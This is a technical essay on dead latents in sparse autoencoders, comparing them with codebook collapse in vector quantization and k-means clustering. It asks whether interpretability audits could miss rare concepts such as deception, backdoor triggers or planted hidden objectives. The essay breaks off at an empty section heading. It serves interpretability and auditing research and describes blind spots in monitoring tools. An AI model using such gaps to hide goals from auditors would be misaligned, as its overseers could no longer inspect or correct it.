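# Do dead latents in sparse autoencoders hide rare, safety-relevant concepts?

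## What a dead latent is, and what it could hide

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. The SAE learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions in the space of the larger model's activity. Each direction, or latent, ideally stands for one concept the model represents, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. In many trained SAEs, a large share of the latents are dead, meaning they never switch on.

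Engineers mostly treat dead latents as a nuisance because they take up memory and computing time and do nothing. But the process that kills latents may also affect which concepts the surviving ones cover, so that rare concepts are left out. An auditor searching the dictionary for deception or a hidden goal would then be reading a list that omits those concepts, with no sign that they are missing.

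### How an SAE works

Researchers use SAEs because single neurons are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this by superposition, which means that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction across many neurons and only a few concepts are present at a time. SAEs are meant to recover those directions.

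Let $x$ be the activation vector at one layer of the model for one token (a word or a piece of a word), with $d$ entries. An encoder turns $x$ into a longer list of $m$ numbers, the latent activations $z$. A decoder then turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the standard version is

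$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where the $W$ terms are learned matrices and the $b$ terms learned constants. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive value. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that belongs to latent $i$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of whichever latents are on, plus a constant.

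Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, the SAE could reconstruct $x$ with thousands of slightly active latents, and no single latent would need to mean anything. A penalty on the number of active latents would be more direct, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the derivative of that number is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to reduce the number. Researchers usually also fix the length of each decoder column at one. Otherwise training could shrink the activations and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without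 increasing sparsity.

The L1 penalty has a side effect, which is that it pushes all activations towards zero, useful ones included. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a design called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

TopK sets the number of active latents directly, so the L1 penalty is unnecessary. A latent is dead under the L1 design if its input to the ReLU never rises above zero, and under TopK if it never ranks among the $k$ largest. In both designs, the ordinary loss gives a dead latent no gradient, so training cannot directly improve it.

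These dictionaries range widely in size. Bricken and colleagues focused on one with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct is its residual, which can contain concepts that are missing from the dictionary.

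### Why an auditor reads latents

To interpret a latent, a researcher collects the texts on which it fires most strongly, writes a short description of what they have in common, and tests that description on new text. Bricken and colleagues found a clear example, a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent was active. When they removed the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to this latent, so anyone studying neurons individually would have missed it.

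Once the latents have descriptions, an auditor can look up a concept in the dictionary, monitor for it while the model runs, or strengthen or weaken it to see how the model's behaviour changes. Templeton and colleagues found latents for backdoors in code, deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and the production of biological weapons. They warned against reading much into the existence of such latents, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Anthropic has since tried SAE latents, among other interpretability tools, in the pre-release alignment assessment described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6.

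An auditor who already suspects something specific has simpler options than an SAE. The usual one is a probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples of the concept, and Barez and colleagues consider such supervised methods more direct for a known target. SAEs are for exploratory work, where nobody has specified in advance what to look for. A gap in the dictionary does the most harm in this kind of work, because an auditor who doesn't know a concept is there can't notice that it has no latent.

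Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted hidden objectives in two language models, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand and arguing for Ptolemaic epicycles. On the model where they ran the comparison, an ordinary SAE did not recover the planted objective as its top-ranked latent. A second dictionary, trained only on what a shared reference dictionary had failed to reconstruct, did. Because the result concerns ranking, it doesn't establish that the ordinary SAE lacked a latent for the objective, or that such a latent had died. But it does show that an auditor relying on the ordinary SAE's top-ranked latent would have missed an objective known to be in the model.

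### The claim under test

The worry about dead latents borrows from an older technique, vector quantization, which rounds each input to the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors called a codebook. Codebooks often collapse, meaning that only a small part of the list is ever in use. Applied to SAEs and safety, the argument has four premises:

1. Collapse favours frequent concepts. The entries that stay in use cover common inputs, and rare inputs end up without an entry of their own.
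2. SAEs collapse in this way, so their dead latents are places that rare concepts could have had.
3. The concepts that matter for safety are rare in the data on which researchers train SAEs.
4. Revival methods, the training steps meant to bring dead latents back into use, do not bring these concepts back.

The conclusion needs all four premises, and each is open to doubt. One premise is that SAEs collapse as codebooks do. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) reports death rates near zero on the language model GPT-2 and above 70% on the protein model AlphaFold3 with identical settings. It traces the deaths to the geometry of the activations, which is distinct from the rarity of concepts. The premise about revival is also uncertain. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, but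 only 7% with them in their largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents. Countermeasures therefore kept many more latents in use, but these percentages don't show which concepts the extra latents represent.

The conclusion could also be true for a reason unrelated to dead latents. The reconstruction error is an average over the training data, so common concepts affect it more than rare ones. An SAE with no dead latents might therefore still miss rare concepts.

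### Unused slots, rare latents and missing concepts

A count of dead latents is easy to produce and hard to interpret, because people use it as evidence about three different conditions.

An unused slot is a latent that will never fire on anything the model processes. Its direction is whatever training left behind, and deleting it would not change any reconstruction. Unused slots reduce the dictionary's effective size to the number of alive latents, which can be far below the advertised number. Templeton and colleagues reported that roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead in their three dictionaries, from smallest to largest.

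A rarely active latent fires so seldom that a sample of text may not trigger it even once. It might respond only to mentions of an obscure chemical, or to the one phrase that triggers a backdoor. Counting activations over too little text would misclassify it as dead, even though the SAE has learned the concept. The remedy is to test the latent on more text, or on text more likely to contain the concept.

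A missing concept is something the model represents for which the dictionary has no dedicated latent. The number of dead latents does not determine which concepts are missing. Bricken and colleagues give an example involving base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents has a single latent for base64 strings. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents, trained on the same model, has three: one responds mainly to letters, one mainly to digits, and one to strings that decode to readable text. Nobody had expected the model to make that last distinction, and a reader of the smaller dictionary would not have learned of it, even though that dictionary's base64 latent was alive and working well.

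Finding concepts that are missing from a dictionary requires a list of concepts from another source. Gao and colleagues put together 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on subjects such as sentiment and language, and measured how well the best single latent did each one. A dictionary's coverage is the share of listed concepts that have a dedicated latent. Gao and colleagues note that their method relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for a model to have. It also can't detect the absence of a concept that nobody thought to list, so an auditor could still miss it.

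### What ten million silent tokens prove

How long must a latent stay silent before anyone can call it dead? Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it stays silent for $n$ tokens in a row is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same threshold. In a sample of that size, a latent that fires once in a million tokens has a negligible chance, about 1 in 22,000, of looking dead. The chance rises to 37% for a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, and to 90% for one that fires once in 100 million. If a latent never fires in the sample, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fires on fewer than about 3 in 10 million tokens.

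A latent can therefore fail this test even if its concept appears many times over a whole training run. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens. A concept present on one token in 100 million would have appeared about 400 times in that data, but a latent that detected it correctly would still fail the 10-million-token test nine times out of ten.

The assumption of independence makes the test seem more reliable than it is. Real concepts come in bursts, since a document about nerve agents mentions them repeatedly and most documents never do. If a latent fires on one token in a million but in bursts of 20, then 10 million tokens of running text contain half a burst on average, and the chance that the latent never fires rises from almost zero to about 61%. Shuffling tokens from many documents together, as Bricken and colleagues did with their training data, weakens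 this effect.

Definitions of a dead latent also differ between groups. *Explanations that Transfer*, a 2026 work on medical search, counts a latent as dead if it fires on neither the training documents nor the training queries, so a latent for anything outside that material would count as dead. Barez and colleagues use the word for latents that never fire or fire extremely rarely, and suggest a firing frequency of 0.01% as a possible cut-off, to be adapted to the case. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) count dead latents over a million samples of artificial data. The right-hand column shows that these differences matter.

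| Source | Test for a dead latent | Firing frequency at which a working latent has a 37% chance of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, during training | No firing in 12,500 steps of 8,192 vectors, about 102 million in all | 1 in 102 million |
| Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | No firing in 10 million tokens | 1 in 10 million |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | No firing in 1 million samples | 1 in 1 million |
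| *Explanations that Transfer* | No firing on one medical corpus or its training queries | Depends on the size of the corpus |
| Barez and colleagues | Firing frequency below 0.01% | Does not apply; every latent below 1 in 10,000 fails |

The 0.01% cut-off is very strict. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, the interpretable latents cluster around a frequency of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the cut-off. "10% dead" may therefore describe quite different situations in two papers.

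None of this shows that dead latents are usually rare latents that happened not to fire. The formula gives the probability that a latent of known frequency doesn't fire in a window of text. The probability that a dead latent represents a rare concept also depends on how many rare latents the dictionary contains, which can't be determined from a window of text. Estimating that requires examining latents that barely fire to see what they do.

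### Latents that barely fire

SynthSAEBench makes this possible because its data is artificial, so the true concepts are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define 16,384 concepts as directions in a 768-dimensional space, set how often each one occurs, and train SAEs with 4,096 latents on the mixture. Some of the SAEs developed dead latents when limited to about 15 active latents per input. The problem was worst in Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested portions of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own. These latents still fired occasionally, but far too rarely for the million-sample test to detect them.

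The near-dead latents don't support the idea that dead latents are really rare ones, because no true concept in this data is rare enough to match them. The rarest has a firing probability of 5 in 10,000, or about 500 occurrences in a million samples, so a latent that tracked it would be all but certain to fire. These probabilities are approximate, because the benchmark imposes a hierarchy in which some concepts can occur only alongside others, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred to change the conclusion. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take the near-dead latents as a sign that training had settled into a poor local minimum, a state that small adjustments can't improve although better states exist.

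The same benchmark shows that dead latents and missing concepts are only loosely connected. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, at least 12,288 concepts must go without a latent of their own even if no latents die. Matching Pursuit, a design that selects its active latents one after another, had no dead latents in any setting and the best reconstructions under the standard configuration, but it was still poor at recovering the true concepts.

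Bricken and colleagues found a similar but odder case in a real language model. Of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary, 168 fired on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million. When they plotted firing frequencies for their dictionaries, many of the plots had two humps. In one plot, the upper hump was around 1 in 100,000 and the lower around 1 in 10 million. They reported informally that almost all the latents in the upper hump were interpretable and almost none in the lower hump were. They concluded that the lower group, which they named the ultralow density cluster, was probably an artifact of SAE training rather than a real property of the model.

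In a replication summarised in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda compared the encoder directions of the latents in this cluster, which are the patterns of activity that switch each latent on. They were nearly identical, and the same direction appeared again when training started from a different random seed. The decoder directions looked random. Hundreds of latents for different rare concepts would not share an encoder direction, because each would need its own trigger. Nanda could find no meaning for the shared direction.

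Anthropic's February 2024 explanation involves a small set of neurons in the language model that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The latents in the cluster had almost all their encoder weight on those neurons. Ordinary latents had similar weight on them but also had substantial weight on other neurons, which made them respond to something in particular.

Anthropic hypothesizes that training never gave the cluster's latents a useful decoder direction. Whenever such a latent fired, it added to both the error and the L1 penalty, so the gradient pushed its activation down, and its weights on most neurons gradually shrank towards zero. The weakly active neurons are different because the SAE subtracts a constant, $b_{\text{pre}}$, before encoding, which leaves the encoder with a nearly constant, nonzero value from each of them. A weight of the opposite sign to that value acts like a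 negative bias, lowering the latent's activation on every input. Each downward push makes these weights larger, and the constants are the same for every latent, so all the failing latents drift towards the same direction.

This explains the similarity between latents and between seeds, since both follow from the model's own average activity. Anthropic asked readers to treat the note like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, so the explanation is tentative. It does fit another observation from Bricken and colleagues, that more of the cluster dies with longer training. On this account, the latents were dying but not yet dead. Bricken and colleagues called them "de facto dead", although a count of dead latents would not include them.

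A longer window makes this error worse. A latent from the lower hump that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of counting as dead over 10 million tokens, but almost no chance over 100 million. A longer window therefore counts more of the genuine rare latents as alive, but also more of the spurious ones.

Rare firing is therefore weak evidence that a latent holds a rare concept. Some rare latents do, and Bricken and colleagues kept finding rarer interpretable ones as they enlarged their dictionaries. Distinguishing these from the ultralow cluster takes more than firing frequency. Even where the two clusters overlapped in frequency, Bricken and colleagues could separate them by also looking at each latent's bias and at how well its encoder and decoder directions agreed. Retraining with a new seed is a less helpful check than it sounds because, according to Barez and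 colleagues, rare latents tend to vary substantially from seed to seed, while the meaningless direction in the ultralow cluster reappeared reliably.

People reading the dictionary may never learn about its dead latents. Automated labelling pipelines, in which a language model writes the descriptions, need texts on which a latent fires. A dead latent has none, so a pipeline can drop it without noting this in the results. Bricken and colleagues reported leaving out the dead and ultralow latents, 460 of 4,096 or about 11%, before they assessed how interpretable the rest were. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers always report the dead share. An auditor loses nothing when a pipeline omits an unused slot. But if the labelling run covers too little text, a working latent for a backdoor's trigger phrase can be left out in the same way, even though the SAE learned it.

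## Codebook collapse in vector quantization and clustering

k-means is a method for summarizing a large set of points by a smaller set of representative points, known as centres. Given $n$ points $x_i$ and $k$ centres $c_j$, it tries to minimize the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-c_{a(i)}\|^2$$

where $a(i)$ is the index of the centre nearest to $x_i$.

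The standard procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, repeatedly assigns every point to the nearest centre, then moves every centre to the mean of the points assigned to it. Neither step can increase the error, so the algorithm eventually converges, though not always to the best solution.

Vector quantization uses the same idea for compression. With $K$ entries, or codes, in the codebook, storing an input takes only the index of the nearest one, or $\log_2 K$ bits. Training can also proceed one input at a time. The nearest code, or winner, moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the input, and every other code stays where it is:

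$$c_j \leftarrow \begin{cases} c_j + \eta\,(x - c_j) & \text{if } c_j \text{ is the code nearest to } x\\ c_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Most recent work on collapse concerns the VQ-VAE, a neural network with a codebook in the middle. An encoder turns an image, a sound or a movement into vectors, the codebook rounds each vector to its nearest code, and a decoder rebuilds the original from the codes. Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*, write the loss as

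$$\mathcal{L} = L(q) + \|\mathrm{sg}[e(x)] - q\|^2 + \gamma\,\|e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[q]\|^2$$

where $e(x)$ is the encoder's output, $q$ is the code nearest to it, $L(q)$ is the error on the task, and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. Only the middle term moves the codes, and the only code in it is the winner. A code that never wins therefore never moves.

### How a code dies

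Suppose the inputs are 4, 6, 14 and 16, and three codes start at 0, 10 and 20. Input 4 is closest to the code at 0, input 16 is closest to the code at 20, and the other two inputs are closest to the middle code. Lloyd's algorithm moves each code to the mean of its inputs, so the outer codes move to 4 and 16 and the middle code stays at 10. In the next round, input 6 is two units from the code at 4 and four units from the middle code, so it switches to the code at 4. Input 14 switches to the code at 16 for the same reason. The outer codes then move to 5 and 15, and the middle code stays at 10 permanently because it has no inputs left.

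The total squared error is now 4, and using all three codes could halve it, for instance by placing them at 4, 6 and 15. But the algorithm has converged, because moving the middle code slightly doesn't change the error. *Beyond Stationarity* (Lu, Koyun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the one-input-at-a-time rule, applied to fixed data with suitable step sizes, converges to a point where the gradient of the k-means error is zero. The codebook at 5, 10 and 15 is such a point, so convergence does not guarantee that every code is in use.

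The middle code died because its two inputs were far apart, which left their mean close to neither. Rarity was not the cause, since the code started with half the data, more than either of the others, and the outcome would be the same if each input occurred a thousand times.

Unused centres are common in practice. *e-means* (2026), which introduces a fast k-means variant, notes that a centre can stop receiving points in any implementation of k-means. Weiss (2026), in *Small Is Not Dead*, cites a run with a million data vectors and 16,384 centres, an average of about 61 vectors per centre. Without a step to recycle idle centres, 26% of the centres ended up with fewer than ten vectors.

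Enlarging a codebook may not help either. Lu and colleagues trained a standard VQ-VAE design with 64-dimensional codes on photographs of faces. It used 66% of the codes in a codebook of 64 (about 40 codes), but only 3% in a codebook of 1,024 (about 30 codes).

### Proposed causes

*Soft Convex Quantization* (2023) describes the cause of collapse as not fully understood. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and the evidence suggests that collapse has more than one cause.

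Łańcucki and colleagues point to how the codebook starts out, and in particular to its scale. The squared distance between an encoder output $e$ and a code $c$ is

$$\|e-c\|^2 = \|e\|^2 - 2\,e\cdot c + \|c\|^2$$

and $\|e\|^2$ is the same for every code. If the codes are much longer than the encoder outputs, $\|c\|^2$ dominates, and the shortest code wins on almost every input. If the codes are short, the middle term decides, so different directions go to different codes and many codes get used.

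They tested several fixes on a speech recognizer, measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of codes in effective use. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 16. Normalizing the encoder outputs raised it only to 16.5. On top of normalization, a tenfold higher learning rate for the codes raised it to 151, while periodically refitting the codebook to recent encoder outputs raised it to 393. All three together gave 574, and the share of speech sounds that the model got wrong fell from 16.9% to 9.8%. In this model, the position of the codes and the speed at which they could move evidently mattered far more than the scale of the encoder outputs alone.

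Lu and colleagues blame encoder drift, which they call the fundamental cause. In their argument, the codebook starts out as a k-means solution, so every code has inputs. The network then trains on one input, $x_1$. The winning code moves, and so do the weights of the encoder. Because all inputs share those weights, the encoder's output for another input, $x_2$, shifts too:

$$E_{\text{new}}(x_2) \approx E_{\text{old}}(x_2) + J(x_2)\,\Delta\theta$$

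Here $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the weights and $J(x_2)$ measures how strongly the output for $x_2$ depends on them. The code previously selected for $x_2$ has not moved, so if the weight change brings the output closer to another code, the old code may never be selected again. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with 16 codes and a cloud of 1,500 points that slides, stretches or splits during training, leaving some codes behind.

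If drift is the cause, larger batches should help, because more codes get an update before the encoder has moved far. Lu and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 64 codes at several batch sizes and found that the quality of the reconstructed images improved steadily as batches grew. This is weak support, because they didn't count dead codes in this test and batch size affects training in other ways. They also reason that a batch containing the whole dataset would eliminate dead codes. That depends on their assumption about the starting point, because the middle code in the example above died even though every round used all the data.

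Collapse can also happen without any drift. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (Fang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares codebooks of 65,536 codes attached to an image encoder with frozen weights. The plain training rule used 0.2% of the codes, or about 130. A rule that tracks moving averages of each code's inputs used 65.5%, and two methods designed to match the distribution of the codes to that of the data used more than 99%. The encoder was the same each time, so the differences must come from how the codebooks learn.

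Zhai, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *VP-VAE*, describe a feedback loop in which codes selected less often early in training receive fewer updates, which makes them less likely to be selected later. *Soft Convex Quantization* similarly describes codes near the encoder's outputs getting a stronger training signal while the rest fall further behind. Such a loop would amplify an imbalance whatever its cause, so either poor initialization or drift could start it.

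### Whether rare inputs lose their codes first

The feedback loop reinforces codes that are close to inputs, including rare inputs. If the data are fixed and a code sits on a small, isolated group, that code is selected every time the group appears, even if the group is rare. Weiss built an example with 20 clusters of 2,000 points, three distant groups of 80 points, and 23 centres. A common initialization method put a centre on each distant group in all ten runs. All three centres survived training in every run, as long as the step for recycling idle centres checked how isolated a small cluster was before removing it.

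Drift changes this, because a code for rare inputs waits longer between updates. Suppose a code wins on a share $p$ of the encoder's outputs and each batch contains $B$ of them, drawn independently. The average number of batches between updates is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^B}$$

With 1,000 encoder outputs per batch, a code chosen for 1% of outputs is updated in practically every batch, while a code chosen for one in 100,000 is updated about once every 100 batches. If the encoder drifts steadily in one direction, its outputs for the rare inputs move about 100 times as far between updates and are more likely to end up nearer to another code. This is a reason to expect rare inputs to lose their codes to drift first. It remains a prediction because the usual measures, utilization and reconstruction quality, don't identify which inputs lost their codes.

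Losing a code also costs some inputs more than others. Weiss proves that if a centre lies at the mean of its points, removing it raises the total squared error by at most

$$|P_j|\,\delta_j$$

where $|P_j|$ is the number of points it serves and $\delta_j$ is the squared distance to the next centre. A small cluster next to another centre is nearly redundant. A small cluster far from everything else can be worth more than a large one. The number of inputs a code wins is therefore a poor guide to what its death would cost.

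Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best codebook has no dead codes. As long as some code still represents inputs that differ from one another, an unused code could take over some of those inputs and lower the error. Dead codes are therefore a sign of failed optimization. But preventing them would not by itself secure codes for rare inputs, because the best codebook divides codes between rare and common inputs to minimize total error.

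### Where the best codebook puts its codes

High-resolution theory, which goes back to Paul Zador and Allen Gersho, describes the best codebook when the number of codes is very large. Zador's theorem describes how fast the smallest achievable error falls as codes are added, and *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (2026) calls it the central result of the classical theory. The companion empirical measure theorem gives the distribution of the codes. *Universal L^s-rate-optimality of L^r-optimal quantizers by dilatation and contraction* (2007) presents both theorems.

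An informal derivation takes only a few steps. Let $p(x)$ be the density of inputs around a point $x$ in $d$-dimensional space, and $\lambda(x)$ the density of codes there. Each code serves a cell of volume about $1/\lambda$, so the cell is about $\lambda^{-1/d}$ wide, and the squared error of an input inside it is proportional to $\lambda^{-2/d}$. The task is to minimize

$$\int p(x)\,\lambda(x)^{-2/d}\,dx \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \int \lambda(x)\,dx = K$$

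At the minimum, moving a code from one region to another must bring no gain. That requires $p\,\lambda^{-2/d-1}$ to be the same everywhere, which gives

$$\lambda(x) \propto p(x)^{d/(d+2)}$$

The exponent is always below one, so codes are spread more evenly than inputs. Suppose inputs are 100 times as dense in a common region as in a rare region of the same size. The table compares the two regions under the best codebook.

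| Dimensions | Codes in the common region for each code in the rare one | Inputs per code, common relative to rare | Squared error per input, rare relative to common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 46 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 91 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

In one dimension, the rare region has 1% of the inputs but about 18% of the codes. In a hundred dimensions, it has just over 1% of the codes. *Distributional Clustering* (2019) treats the mismatch between the distributions of centres and inputs as a defect of k-means, because the centres have heavier tails than the data and their distribution never converges to the data's, however many centres there are. Heavier tails are useful for studying rare inputs, but this advantage nearly disappears in high dimensions.

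The relevant dimension is that of the data, which can be much lower than that of the space containing them. *Asymptotics of the quantization problem on metric measure spaces* (2025) proves a version of Zador's theorem for data on a lower-dimensional surface, with the surface's dimension in place of the space's. The middle rows of the table could therefore apply to vectors with thousands of entries if those vectors vary in only a few directions.

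### Clusters of unequal size

The theory assumes that even rare regions contain many codes. When codes are scarce, the question is whether a rare group gets one at all. Consider a codebook with one code to spare and two possible uses for it. A rare group of $n$ inputs currently shares a code at distance $\rho$, so giving it a code of its own would save about $n\rho^2$ in squared error. The alternative is to split a common cluster of $N$ inputs. If that cluster has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ along its widest direction, splitting it down the middle saves $(2/\pi)N\sigma^2$, or about $0.64\,N\sigma^2$. The rare group gets the code only if

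$$\rho > 0.8\,\sigma\sqrt{N/n}$$

A rare group can make up for its small size by being far from the common cluster. It has to be about 8 standard deviations away if the common cluster is 100 times as large, and about 80 if the common cluster is 10,000 times as large.

Studies of k-means describe the same trade-off. *An Aposteriorical Clusterability Criterion for k-Means++ and Simplicity of Clustering* (2017) shows that the optimum can split one cluster and merge another into the pieces, even when a different partition would keep the two well apart. Splitting a cluster reduces the k-means error more when that cluster is larger, and merging a cluster increases the error more when the merged cluster is larger. *Clustering* (2018) notes that k-means may cut through a dense cloud of points and group part of it with distant points, because having too many points in one cluster adds a lot to the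 error.

Researchers call this the uniform effect, since it produces clusters of similar size. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, credits the observation to Xiong and colleagues in 2006 and describes how the centres of small clusters gradually move into large ones. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) finds the same preference in several methods for training image models without labels, and shows that these methods are variants of k-means. High-resolution theory gives a similar result. In a hundred dimensions, the best codebook assigns almost the same number of inputs to each code, so a region with much less than $1/K$ of the data is unlikely to get its own code unless it is well separated from the rest.

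More codes help k-means find small groups. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives an example with one large group and two small ones. K-means fails to recover the groups with three centres, but with six it finds both small groups correctly and splits the large one into four. Each further split of a large cluster reduces the error less than the one before, until giving a small group its own code reduces it more.

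Another option is to give rare inputs more weight. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) reviews methods that do this for points in small clusters and reports that they become sensitive to noise, because the weighting also increases the influence of outliers. Squared error and frequency alone are not enough to distinguish a meaningful rare group from a few stray points.

Even when every code is in use, the optimal codebook can assign several codes to a common cluster and none to a rare group, so the bias towards frequent inputs does not depend on collapse. Collapse can worsen this bias by reducing the number of working codes, which leaves fewer for rare groups after the large clusters have been split.

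### Full utilization is not balanced use

Papers on collapse usually report utilization, which counts a code as used if it is selected at least once, no matter how often. In *GeoMotionGPT*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a VQ-VAE with 512 codes on recordings of human movement, and every code was used on their evaluation data. But the most-used code was selected 7,971 times, about eight times the average of 972. The Gini coefficient was 0.405, where 0 means all codes are selected equally often and a value close to 1 means a single code is selected nearly every time.

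Perplexity captures some of this imbalance. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, define it as the exponential of the entropy of code use:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{j} q_j \ln q_j\Big)$$

where $q_j$ is the share of inputs that code $j$ wins. If all 100 codes in a codebook win equally often, the perplexity is 100. If one code wins 90% of the inputs and the other 99 share the rest equally, utilization is still 100% but the perplexity is only 2.2.

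Neither measure is much use for finding out whether rare inputs have codes. A code that wins once in a million inputs adds so little to the entropy that merging it into another code would change the perplexity by less than 0.002%. Perfectly even use is also undesirable, because a code for something rare should win rarely. Ye and colleagues' own tokenizer, whose loss includes a term that rewards even use, lowered the Gini coefficient to 0.358, but its reconstruction error was 0.360, against 0.242 for the ordinary VQ-VAE. If 512 codes were used perfectly evenly, each would win one input in 512, so no code could be reserved for a movement that occurs once in 100,000.

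High utilization does not guarantee good reconstructions. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, a method that rounds each coordinate to a fixed grid used all of its codes but had a higher squared error (0.272) than the moving-average codebook (0.217), which left a third of its codes unused. Across 13 methods, the quality of the reconstructed images tracked squared error almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.996) and utilization only loosely (−0.540). But squared error is an average, so a codebook can score well on it while reconstructing rare inputs badly.

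### Where the comparison with SAEs breaks down

An SAE is trained on activations from a frozen model, so its input distribution is fixed. Encoder drift in Lu and colleagues' sense, where the network that supplies the vectors keeps changing them, therefore cannot explain dead latents. The SAE's own encoder changes during training, but this does not alter the activations the SAE has to reconstruct. Codes can still die when the inputs are fixed, as the frozen image encoder shows, but fixed inputs remove the clearest reason for expecting rare inputs to lose their codes first.

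A larger difference is that an SAE can represent each input with many latents, while vector quantization assigns it a single code. If ten concepts can each be present or absent, a codebook needs 1,024 codes to cover every combination, but an SAE could cover them with ten latents. In vector quantization, a vector made up mostly of common concepts with a trace of a rare one is assigned to a code for the common ones. In an SAE, a latent for the rare concept can fire without displacing the latents for the common ones.

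For the same reason, the $d/(d+2)$ law and the distance threshold for rare groups do not apply to SAEs. Both assume that every input belongs to exactly one cell around one code. SAE training also uses averaged squared error, which favours common concepts, but finding how frequent a concept must be to get a latent requires a separate calculation.

Vector quantization assigns every input to its nearest code, so a rare input without its own code shares one with inputs it may not resemble. An SAE can instead reconstruct the common part of an activation and leave the rare part in the reconstruction error.

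## Why latents die in sparse autoencoders

Encoder drift has been ruled out, so the cause of dead latents in SAEs must be in the activations or in how the SAE learns from them. In the models where death is most severe, nearly all the latents are dead before training begins. This counts against the idea that dead latents used to detect rare concepts, because rarity should then play some part in their death.

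### Four routes to death

The encoder computes a number for each latent, called its pre-activation, and ReLU or TopK then determines whether the latent fires. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes each latent by the region of activation space in which it fires. Under ReLU, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Under TopK, it is a group of pyramid-shaped regions where the latent's pre-activation is higher than almost all the others. A latent is dead if its region contains no data.

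A ReLU latent is dead when its pre-activation is negative on every input. The derivative of ReLU is zero for negative inputs, so the latent's encoder weights get no gradient. Its decoder column gets none either, because the SAE multiplies that column by the latent's activation, which is zero.

A latent with a positive pre-activation on many inputs can still die if TopK never selects it. Simon and colleagues apply ReLU before the TopK selection, so latents in their SAEs can die this way or by never having a positive pre-activation.

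A latent can also start out alive and die during training because of the sparsity penalty. Simon and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, using four penalty strengths. No latents were dead at the start, but at the highest strength about 80% died.

Too high a learning rate could also kill latents, if one large update pushes a latent's pre-activation so low that no input can switch it on again. The evidence for this is inconsistent. Simon and colleagues write that the learning rate alone raised the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90% on artificial data. But their caption to the same results says that without a correction for the mean activation, more than 84% of latents were dead at all but the highest learning rate, while with the correction, fewer than 6% were dead at any learning rate.

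### Death before the first training step

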